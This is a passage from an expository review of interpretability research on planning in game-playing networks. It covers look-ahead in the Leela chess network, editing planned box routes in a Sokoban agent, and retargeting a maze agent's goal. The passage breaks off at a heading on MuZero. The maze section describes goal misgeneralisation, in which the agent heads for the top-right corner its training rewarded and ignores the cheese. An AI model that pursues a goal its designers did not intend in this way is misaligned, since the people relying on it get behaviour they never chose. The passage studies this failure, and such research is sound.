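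Probes could predict the target squares of the opponent's moves with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no strong effect when they differed from the squares of the player's moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's replies may have been too obvious in their puzzles, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the player's first move look any worse.

Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line. The test used positions where the network was split between two first moves, A and B, each with a clear continuation on separate squares. Only about 600 of more than four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in line B often raised the odds of first move A, and vice versa. This suggests that the network stores information about the two lines on different squares and uses both. The rise in A is not separate evidence, though, because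 the probabilities sum to 1 and anything that weakens B tends to help A. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per pattern.

Findings about particular heads may also depend on how strongly a network is set to play. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied Maia-3, another network with one token per square, which imitates human players of any chosen rating. When the rating was raised from 700 to 2500 with the weights unchanged, the heads that mattered for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) were 0.5 to 0.9 layers deeper on average. The shift was no larger for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one, so it doesn't seem to reflect how far ahead the network has to look.

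### Solutions that the last layers discard

Jenner and colleagues' 2024 study used only puzzles that Leela solves. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied puzzles it gets wrong. To see which move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and applied the usual output step. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using selection rules similar to those of the 2024 study, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles.

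In 87% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network chose a quiet move instead. In 97% of cases, however, the network's value estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so the errors were not simply a failure to evaluate the sacrifice correctly.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could identify that square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Zeroing the single connection in L12H12 again reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one example, the right move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

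A move at an intermediate layer could be correct by chance, especially since there are many layers where this could happen. To rule this out, Sandmann and colleagues took the puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move was still ranked first one layer before the end. When they cut the L12H12 connection, the correct move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In at least those cases, the intermediate solution depended on information about the future move.

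Their explanation is that the last layers favour safe play. They took measures such as king safety and threats from Stockfish's evaluation and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them:

Δc = Σ π(m)[c(s_m) − c(s)].

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c(s) is the measure in the current position, and c(s_m) is the measure after the move. Early and middle layers gave higher probability to moves that created threats and exposed the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

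To test whether this shift causes the errors, they calculated which direction in the activations would most increase each preference, then moved the activations the opposite way. The best edit, applied after layer 13, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the separate set of forgotten puzzles. Random vectors of the same length did much worse.

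This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors, but part of the gain probably came from making the network more aggressive, whether or not it had already found the solution. The edit was large, about half the length of a typical activation vector, and most of these puzzles reward attacking play. With the edit, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, compared with 62.4% of the forgotten ones.

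The network probably makes these errors because it learned from ordinary games that cautious moves work well, and applies this to rare positions where they don't. The training objective does not explain the errors. Sandmann and colleagues ran the tree search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave the right move 93.1% of the weight. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The full engine can correct such errors if it searches long enough.

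The forgotten puzzles show that a plan variable can be readable and affect the output without deciding the move. In log odds, a fall from 5.8% to 1.0% is a large effect, even though the network was not going to play the move in either case. To show that look-ahead decides a move, an experimenter has to check whether removing it changes which move the network ranks first. Even then, the result holds only for positions in which later layers don't override the look-ahead, so finding the mechanism is not enough to predict what the network will play.

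### Tracing features and steering them

Patching a whole square doesn't show which information stored there matters. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate that information in BT4, a later and larger Leela network that also has 15 layers. They trained sparse replacements for the network's layers. Each works like a sparse autoencoder, but predicts its layer's output from the layer's input instead of reconstructing its own input. Each had a dictionary of 16,384 features, with 30 active on any one square. For the attention layers, a feature also shows which squares its information came from.

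Lin and colleagues then edited the network's activations on a square by adding αad, where α is a scaling factor, a is the feature's activation and d is its direction. Setting α = −1 removes the feature's contribution. To trace the pathway behind a move, they removed the active features one at a time, kept those whose removal most changed the move's probability, and measured how removing each one changed the features in later layers.

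In the main example, White can checkmate immediately by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen (Qxh7+). A white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and a black knight on g7 blocks Black's rook on f7 from recapturing. The network gave this move 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture on g7 (fxg7+).

One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook defends along its row. It was active on g7 but not on h7, which is correct because a knight blocks the rook from defending h7. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature's activation from g7 to h7, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, and several later features for a queen attack on h7 switched off. This is closer to setting an object variable than the patches in T82, because the edit gives one property of one square a chosen value, and the move becomes less attractive for the reason that value implies, namely that h7 is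 defended.

Removing the white pawn on g2 from the input made the network choose the checkmate. Leaving the pawn there and removing the feature that detects it had the same effect.

| Move | Original position | Pawn removed from the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7+ | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The match is impressive but not very surprising, because the feature is in the network's first layer and mostly just encodes a pawn that is already in the input. It is harder to explain why the pawn matters. Lin and colleagues suggest that it leads the network to evaluate its position as secure and so play too cautiously, which would fit the preference for safety that Sandmann and colleagues describe. But when Lin and colleagues edited the later features in this explanation, the probabilities changed by only two to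 four percentage points, compared with the 62 points gained by removing the pawn feature. Most of the effect must therefore arise in some other way. The stand-ins also reproduce the layers only approximately, so their features may not capture some of the computation.

Lin and colleagues also traced a checkmate in two with the same key moves as the earlier example, a knight sacrifice on g6 and a rook move to h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and a feature in the last layer carried this information to g6. This agrees with the account of look-ahead in T82 and adds detail about what the network stores on h4. However, removing such features only tests whether the network depends on them. None of these studies replaced the rook's future square with another and checked whether the network changed its first move to suit the new plan, as researchers have done with planned box routes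 in Sokoban.

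## Sokoban agents: changing the route planned for a box

Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. Researchers edited a Sokoban-playing agent's memory to favour a longer route for a box, and in most cases the agent then pushed the box along that route.

### The puzzle and the agent

The agent moves around an 8×8 grid with walls and has to push four boxes onto four targets. When it moves into a box, the box moves one square in the same direction if the square beyond is free. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box at the mouth of a corridor can block the agent from everything behind it. One careless push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to work out the route before touching a box.

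Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent with a 2019 design called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). The network is recurrent, so it carries a memory from one move to the next. It is also convolutional, so it updates each square's part of the memory mainly from that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. Each layer's memory is an 8×8 array with 32 numbers at every position, so the numbers at one position can describe the matching square of the board. The network has three layers and runs all of them three times before each move, and each run is called a "tick".

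The agent learned from reward alone. It lost a little for every step, gained some for each box on a target and gained much more for finishing a level. After 250 million steps it solved 97.3% of new levels. The agent is model-free and has no built-in search procedure. Even so, DRC agents solve more levels if they have to stand still for a few steps at the start, as we would expect if they use the time to plan.

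### An arrow on each square

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent stores its plan square by square, and they probed for two plan variables. The agent direction of a square is the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. The box direction is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Both can also take the value "never". If the agent is going to push a box two squares to the right and then one down, the three squares the box leaves have the box directions "right", "right" and "down". We can picture the plan as a chain of arrows from the box to its target. The experimenters can label the squares only after the episode ends, because the labels depend on what the agent does later.

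Each linear probe takes the 32 numbers at one position as input and needs only 160 weights for the five values. Most squares have the value "never", so plain accuracy would make the probes look better than they are. The table therefore reports the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five values. The ranges cover the three layers.

| What the probe reads | Agent direction | Box direction |
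|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Memory, 3×3 squares | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The single-square baseline is very weak because one square of the raw board shows only what is there now. Comparing window sizes is more informative. Adding the neighbouring squares doubles the baseline's score but improves the memory probes only a little, so most of the information about a square's arrow is stored at that square. An untrained DRC would be a stronger control than the raw board, since its layers also mix information from nearby squares.

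The agent seems to store its plan by location on the board, much like the future-move squares in Leela, rather than as a list of moves such as "left, left, up". Bush and colleagues tested for such a list by training probes on a layer's whole memory to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. Although these probes had 64 times as many weights, they did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

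The arrows also become more accurate while the agent stands still. In one set of levels, the agent had to avoid blocking a corridor with a box because it still had work to do at the far end. It solved at least half the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three idle steps when it was fourteen squares long. During those steps, its planned path grew backwards from the far end towards the entrance.

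### Writing a longer route into the memory

To test whether the agent follows these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels in which three boxes stand next to targets and the fourth can reach its target by a short or a long route. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. As in Othello-GPT, the edit adds the probe's vector for the desired value, here to the memory at one square.

In one of the levels, the experimenters proceeded as follows.

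1. They added the vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and repeated this at every step.
2. They added the vector for "right" at the box's starting square, because the long route begins with a push to the right. They repeated this until the box had left the square.
3. They let the agent play, and after four steps they read the arrows from its memory with the probe.
4. They counted the edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

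The edit closes the short route and specifies only the first push of the long one. After four steps, the probe showed a plan along the long route, most of which the network must have computed itself. This is better evidence than a changed first move, which could be a simple reflex.

In a second set of levels, the agent itself had a short and a long path to the boxes, and Bush and colleagues edited the agent directions in the same way. Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length. The table gives the success rates in percent, averaged over five sets of vectors.

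| Layer edited | Agent route: probe | Agent route: random | Box route: probe | Box route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random edits did surprisingly well in some runs. For agent routes, their success rates had standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points across the five sets. Many kinds of disturbance can probably stop the agent from taking the short route, which leaves only the long one. Consistent with this, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes when the experimenters edited only the start of the long route. The clearest evidence is therefore the box-route edit at layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

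A different set of levels tested whether edits can improve the agent's play. In each level, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target blocks the corridor. Without time to think, the agent solved none of 200 such levels. Adding an arrow that sent the box out of the way, or one that sent the agent into the corridor, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. Damage to the network does not easily explain this improvement, since random damage should rarely produce a better plan.

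The most effective layer depended on which vector was used. At layer 2, the agent vector worked well and the box vector did no better than random vectors, while at layer 3 the box vector was much more effective than the agent vector. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network checks for conflicts between its agent and box plans at layer 2 or just after it.

As in Othello-GPT, the layer where a probe is most accurate is not always the best one to edit. The box probe was most accurate at layer 2, but box routes were easiest to change at layer 3. The mismatch was larger in a nine-layer DRC that ran only once per move. Probes could read its box directions at layers 6 to 8, slightly more accurately at 8 than at 6, but edits were far more successful at layer 6. A 24-block network without memory also had readable arrows, and experimenters could change its routes by editing the first block, although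 probes were more accurate at later blocks.

### Harder levels, and what happens when the editing stops

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested edits on the hardest standard levels. The study shares an author with the work by Bush and colleagues and adapts their probes, so it is not fully independent, but it used a separately trained DRC and a different edit. The study's box-direction probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

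The edit makes the smallest change to the activations h that raises a probe's score to a chosen level α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − h·p) p/‖p‖².

Here p is the probe's vector for the desired direction. If the score h·p is already above α, nothing changes. Otherwise the edit raises the score to exactly α, because p·p/‖p‖² equals 1. The edit also sets the scores of the other directions to zero. Taufeeque and colleagues applied the edit only at the current square of the relevant box, target or agent, and counted how often the agent's action changed as intended.

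| Probe | F1 (%) | Average effect (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box the agent moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target it fills next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The best-case figure is lenient because it counts a success if any of the three alternatives to the original direction works. One reason to use it is that the agent often does not follow an edit that would push a box into an obvious dead end, even when it follows edits to other directions. The average effect for box directions, 49.3%, includes these failures. The other three probes had little effect by either measure, even though the probe for the next box was fairly accurate.

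Differences between the experiments may explain why the result for agent directions is weak here, while the earlier table shows success rates above 90%. Bush and colleagues edited a whole stretch of the short path at every step, in levels designed to have a workable alternative, whereas Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square on hard levels, where most other moves are bad. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the agent prioritizes box directions and uses agent directions mainly where the box plan doesn't determine its path, such as on the way to a distant group of boxes.

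Edits often lost their effect once the experimenters stopped applying them. In a nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues used box-direction edits to lead the agent along a roundabout route for four steps. When they stopped on the fifth step, the agent worked out a shorter route and took that instead. The agent usually abandoned worse plans in this way. When two routes were equally good, an edit on the first step could be enough to commit the agent to one.

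Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the unedited squares still held information that contradicted the new plan. Later layers in Othello-GPT restore a flipped disc in a similar way. But replanning also makes sense for a working planner, because the agent sees the real board at every step and the shorter route is still there. An experimenter can therefore set the plan without changing what the agent prefers, but has to keep setting it if the agent prefers another route. Bush and colleagues repeated their edits in their main experiment, so it doesn't show how long their routes would have lasted otherwise.

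The same study explains why extra time helps. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. When the experimenters gave it six idle steps first, about 75% of these early circles disappeared. The accuracy of the box plan also rose faster during circles (0.96 percentage points per step) than at comparable times in other episodes (0.60). The agent therefore seems to make most of the circles to gain time for planning.

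### How the network builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the weights of the network from the 2024 study to find out how it builds its plans. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers at each board position. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all positions, so it forms a map of the board. The researchers inspected and labelled the 96 channels by hand.

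Many channels each hold one kind of arrow. In a "box right" channel, a strong activation at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there, so we can read the plan without training a probe. There are 59 of these *path channels*: 20 hold box moves, 10 hold agent moves and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 channels mark things such as targets, pass on the next action or have no clear meaning.

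Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50 steps away, so one square can hold two directions at once. If one box is about to cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, a long-term channel holds "down" until the first box has passed. "Down" then moves to a short-term channel.

To test whether planning depends on the path channels, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the memory of these channels at every step. The network could still recompute them from the current board and the channels left intact. Erasing all 59 path channels reduced the share of medium-difficulty levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. Part of the gap comes from the larger number of path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still reduced the share by 41.3%. These results show that the agent plays much worse without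 the stored plan, which the edits had not shown.

They also edited the channels directly and counted how often the agent took one of the alternative actions. The rate was 86.3% for box-move channels and 82.5% for the 2024 box probe, a small difference given the margins of error. For agent-move channels it was 53.2%, well above the probe's 20.7%. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

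A route grows through *extension kernels*. A kernel is the 3×3 grid of weights with which a convolution computes a square's new value from the old values around it. Let R(x) be the "box right" activation at square x of a row. If we leave out the network's gates, which control how much of each update gets through, the extension kernels add approximately

aR(x − 1) + bR(x + 1)

to the new value of R(x), with a and b positive. The first term extends a path forwards and the second extends it backwards.

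Suppose a box is on square 1 and its target is on square 6. The kernels that read the board start a path at both ends, putting a "right" arrow on square 1 and another on square 5, where the box will be before its last push. One update adds arrows on squares 2 and 4, and the next fills square 3 from both sides. Other parts of the network add negative values past the target and behind the box to keep the kernels from spreading activation there. Separate kernels turn corners by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller, so a path tends to go straight as long as it can.

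These kernels have been tested less directly than the channels. The original network fails on some large boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the memory by 1.2, the network solved a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards (including the outer walls). It also solved zigzag levels as large as 25×25, up from 15×15. This supports the explanation that the original network fails because activations fade as a path gets longer. However, the researchers scaled all the kernels that carry the memory forward, and scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well. Scaling also doesn't show what happens without the extension kernels. The neat pattern of weights is an average over many kernels, and most individual kernels differ from it, often because they are shifted or cover an extra square or two.

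The network uses the same kernels to abandon dead ends. When a path runs into a wall, the wall's negative value spreads back along the path and weakens it, which lets another branch grow. To test this, the researchers made the negative values positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route through a wall. The researchers also tested the change on cases from 512 levels in which a planned arrow had suddenly weakened next to a negative square. It prevented the weakening 85.1% of the time in long-term channels and 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative values in those channels have other functions too.

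One of those functions is choosing between alternative paths. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so the network chooses the direction with the strongest activation. In a level with two equally good routes, right-then-down and down-then-right, both were active at first, but one soon disappeared. When Taufeeque and colleagues set the weights between the "right" and "down" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. The result is clean but comes from a single constructed level. Four other networks trained from different random starting points had similar kernels, and most of them showed the same pattern of suppression.

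The strongest path is usually the shortest one, since short paths connect sooner. To separate strength from length, the researchers wrote a 13-square route and a 7-square route into the memory, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer route. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, it chose the short one. The network apparently favours whichever path connects first or arrives with more activation, rather than comparing the lengths of finished routes.

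This account does not explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether the agent has a world model

The agent receives the whole board at every step, so it would be unsurprising if it represented the current state. It remains unclear whether the agent has learned a predictive world model, a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.

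Bush and colleagues argue that the agent has an implicit world model, because its memory represents future actions together with their effects on the boxes. In some levels the agent first plans to push two boxes to the same target and then redirects one of them, as if it had predicted that the first box would fill the target. When the experimenters block a planned route with a wall mid-game, the agent finds a way round. More concretely, the extension kernels encode that a box pushed right from square x arrives at x + 1, and the negative values at walls encode which pushes are impossible. Taufeeque and colleagues regard these as components of a transition model, which is another name for the predictive function.

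However, the arrows represent what the agent is going to do, whereas a predictive model should also give the result of pushes the agent would never choose. No one has shown that the network computes a future board, with the box on its new square, the old square empty and the agent standing behind the box. The network also plans box routes in levels from which the experimenters have removed the agent, so no box can move. Bush and colleagues interpret this as a general search for routes between boxes and targets, but a model that predicted the effects of actions would have nothing to predict in those levels. The agent also misses some important consequences, and in one simple level it keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target.

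In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once and compared their values, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search in this way. The later work found rival paths active together and a mechanism that chooses between them. But the choice depends on the strength of the activations, and the test with the two unfinished routes suggests that this strength is a poor measure of how much reward a route would bring.

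The network seems to have learned local rules about how boxes move, which it can perhaps use only to extend routes. These rules amount to less than a model of the game but more than a set of stored reactions. Even the plan variables are less closely tied to objects than "the route of a box" suggests. Each arrow belongs to a square and applies to whichever box is there next, so to redirect a particular box, an experimenter has to edit the squares along its way. A better test for a predictive model would force a push that the agent had not planned and check whether the memory represents the resulting board before the agent sees it.

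## A maze agent: changing where it represents the goal

The Sokoban edits changed the route an agent planned for a box. In a maze-solving agent, researchers instead changed where the network represented the goal and let the agent find its own route. The agent often walked towards the false location, though less reliably than when the goal was really there.

### An agent with two destinations

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that steers a mouse from the bottom left of a maze to a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the network for earlier work on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal its designers did not intend. The network has 15 convolutional layers and no memory, and it receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. It earned reward only for reaching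 the cheese, which during training was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right.

When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in about 5,200 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model predicted whether it would with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps between those two. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was closer to the corner.

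### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16×16 map of the maze, for a total of 32,768 numbers. To find the useful channels, Turner, Mini and colleagues (March 2023, in a blog post with the same title) ran the network on a maze with and without cheese, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and looked through the channels that differed. Channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When they moved the cheese, the positive values moved with it. They found ten more such channels by eye, without training a probe.

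To check what these channels carry, Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in all eleven with those from a run on another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. In 200 mazes, these replacements changed the most probable action at the decision square 11% of the time, compared with 40% when the cheese was in a different place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

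Averaged over all squares of the maze, the difference was much smaller. The action probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%, so moving the cheese did not increase the change. The average effect of the cheese channels may be small because most squares are in corridors, where the agent has little to decide.

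### Writing in a false location

The simplest edit sets one activation in channel 55, at the position that matches the target square, to +5.5 at every step. In some mazes the mouse then went to the target and ignored the real cheese. A second edit sets the matching activation to +1.0 in all eleven channels.

To measure the effect, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path from the start to each square and calculated

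P = (p₁p₂…pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ to pₜ are the probabilities that the agent gives to the t correct steps. This is the average probability per step (a geometric mean), which allows a fair comparison between long and short paths. It is not a success rate. If P is 0.65 on a ten-step path, the chance of walking the path without a single wrong step is only about 1.3%, although the mouse may still arrive after a detour.

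In 13×13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 over all target squares when the experimenters edited channel 55 alone, and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. To reduce noise, these tests used mazes without any other cheese, so they measure how well the edit attracts the mouse, but not how often the mouse goes to the target square when there is real cheese elsewhere. The evidence for that is a set of example mazes.

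Success depended heavily on the target's location. P fell as the target moved away from the path between the start and the top-right corner, and was lower in larger mazes. The edit still raised P above the unedited baseline at every distance. In a comment on the blog post, one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time, but nobody had measured these rates.

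### Why control was only partial

Some of the failures occur because the edit is incomplete. Real cheese attracts the mouse more than an edit to the eleven channels does, so other parts of the network must also represent the cheese's location. When the maze contains real cheese, those parts presumably still represent its true location after the edit. This redundancy also explains why setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse only slightly less likely to seek the cheese.

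Even a perfect edit would often fail to redirect the mouse, because the agent often ignores real cheese. When Mini and colleagues patched in the channels from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead. It behaves much the same way when real cheese is far from the top-right corner, so this failure does not show that the edit set the variable badly.

The researchers had some success in separately adjusting the mouse's attraction to the cheese and its attraction to the top-right corner. Subtracting the "cheese vector", the difference between the activations with and without cheese, made the mouse ignore the cheese in most mazes. Using random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour incoherent. Adding the cheese vector had no effect, perhaps because the network already detects the cheese. A second vector came from comparing a maze that has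 a path to the extreme top-right corner with one that doesn't. Adding this vector strengthened the attraction to the corner, but subtracting it did not weaken that attraction.

A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (July 2023), traced part of this pull to channels near the output. The total activation of one channel, number 121, indicates "go up". When the cheese was in its training region, a high total almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases with a high total, but this usually took it towards the corner and away from the cheese.

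In 1,000 mazes with cheese at the bottom right, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel makes the mouse go up. It is weaker evidence that the channel represents the corner as a goal, since any edit that discourages going up should help when the cheese is at the bottom.

### "Retarget the search"

The maze edits are a small-scale test of a proposal that John Wentworth made in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth suggests redirecting an AI system in three steps:

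1. Find the system's internal concept of what we want it to pursue, such as the user's intentions.
2. Find the general-purpose search process with which it works out how to reach its goals.
3. Set the target of that process to the concept.

According to Wentworth, this would completely solve "inner alignment", the problem of making a trained system pursue the goal its designers chose. The designers would still have to decide which goal to choose, and Wentworth does not consider the proposal robust enough for a superintelligence. He explicitly assumes that both the concept and the search process exist. The proposal also requires that the search read its target from somewhere an experimenter can edit, and that the system have no other drive that competes with the search.

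The maze network has a variable for the location of the cheese. But a commenter on the 2023 blog post asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation when it could encode a belief about where the cheese is. On this view, the edit leaves the goal unchanged and gives the network a false location for the cheese. One of the researchers replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever machinery draws the mouse to a place that normally contains cheese, so changing the place is part of changing the motivation.

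The objection seems right about the edit's limits. The channels hold a state variable, and changing it can send the mouse to another square, but it can't make the mouse avoid cheese or visit two squares in order. The commenter expected edits to beliefs to become unreliable in a smarter agent with complicated plans. The researcher agreed that retargeting was probably impractical for a generally intelligent system, and was more interested in how motivations form during training.

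At least eleven of the network's channels carry information about the target, but they are not all interchangeable. Editing channel 88 had nearly the same effect as editing channel 55, while editing channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze.

There is also little evidence that the network performs a search. It can find a route to a location in wall layouts it has never encountered, so it has some general ability to navigate. But the straight-line distance to the cheese seems to affect its choice even when the number of steps is the same, which would not happen if it only compared path lengths. The Sokoban networks, which extend planned box routes from both ends, come closer to a search.

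The assumption that only the represented location of the cheese drives the agent fails most clearly. When that location is changed, the agent still tends to move towards the corner, and the experimenters could not subtract this tendency.

### The argument over the proposal

Results from a maze network with 3.5 million parameters don't show whether more capable systems will meet these conditions. In the comments on Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that they would. He argued that search takes more computation than rules of thumb, so a trained system may consider only a few plans. Most of its intelligence would then be in how it generates those plans, and a new target might not change that process. Shah also pointed out that retargeting needs very good tools for reading networks, while some other safety methods still give partial benefits with poor ones.

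Wentworth replied that good rules of thumb need not be tied to one goal. For example, the straight-line distance between any two points in a maze, ignoring the walls, gives a rough estimate of the path between them. People can also work out how to do arbitrary new tasks, which suggests that their search is retargetable. Shah eventually accepted that a system could have the structure Wentworth described and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but still expected real systems to be more closely adapted to what they were trained for.

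Another commenter made a similar point with the chess engine Stockfish. If we wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible, its search would still work, but its fast judgements about who is winning would be useless. A retargeted system might therefore lose to systems built for their goals. A defender answered that it might still be good enough if competition was not too fierce. The maze agent partly supports the critics, since it pursues even real cheese less reliably when the cheese is far from the region where the agent was trained to find it.

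The target may also be much harder to specify than a square in a maze. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) argues that a system's concepts of the things we care about could be too fuzzy to use as the target of a search.

### Agents with several goals

Two later projects looked for editable goals in agents with more than one task. *Can We Change the Goals of a Toy RL Agent?* (June 2025) tested Wentworth's idea on a transformer with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a game of gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes on the agent's activations could predict what it was about to pursue, but probes on the raw observation did equally well. Steering the agent towards other goals with the probe vectors failed.

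Changing the weights worked better than steering. The researcher trained copies of the agent on single goals, such as hunting cows, and transferred the most useful weight changes into the original. Changing between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the specially trained copy, but each goal needed its own training and its own weights. The researcher concludes that the agent has adjustable reflexes for particular goals, with no sign of a general process that could take an arbitrary target. The failed steering is weaker evidence for this conclusion, because the agent could represent its goals in a form that linear probes miss.

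*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, follows up on the cheese experiments. Its agent has to collect a blue, a green and a red key in that order, opening a lock with each, and then reach a gem. The thesis reports that the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths. It reports no separate channels for each object, unlike the earlier work, which found channels for the cheese.

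In a cross-shaped maze without locks, the agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it take the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. This is impressive control for a single number, but the researcher had to try many values to learn which key each led to, so unlike the cheese edit, this edit doesn't set a variable to a known value.

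Setting values in the maps to zero had a more predictable effect. Strong negative values seemed to mark places the agent still had to visit, and they moved towards zero once it had collected the object there. When the researcher set the values to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent went to the fourth arm in every test, regardless of which object was in which arm. The edit therefore controls where the agent goes rather than which kind of object it seeks. Zero is also within the normal range of these activations, whereas many of the other successful edits in the thesis used values far outside it.

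### Editing the corridors

A route through a maze depends on its walls as well as its goal. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited how transformers represent the walls of a maze they receive as text. The text lists the pairs of connected squares, with a semicolon after each pair, then gives the start and the target, and the network has to write out the path. Their two networks, nicknamed Stan and Terry, solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

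In the first layer, attention heads copy information about the two connected squares to the semicolon after them. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer and used decision trees to find the features that indicate each connection. Terry had one feature per connection. Stan combined a feature for each connection with a general feature active for all connections. Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier edits with linear probes failed on networks like Stan because moving along a single probe direction would also disturb the general feature.

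To add a connection, the experimenters switched its feature on at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set the feature to zero. An edit counted as a success if the network then wrote the path for the altered maze. Adding connections worked more often than removing them. In Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and removals in none. The removal test was not fair, because its mazes contained an extra connection to delete, which made the text longer than anything in training, and Stan cannot handle such texts even without an edit. The additions are more informative because they show that Stan could sometimes use an extra connection written into its activations, although it failed when the same connection appeared in the text.

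## MuZero: whether its learned states contain the objects in the game

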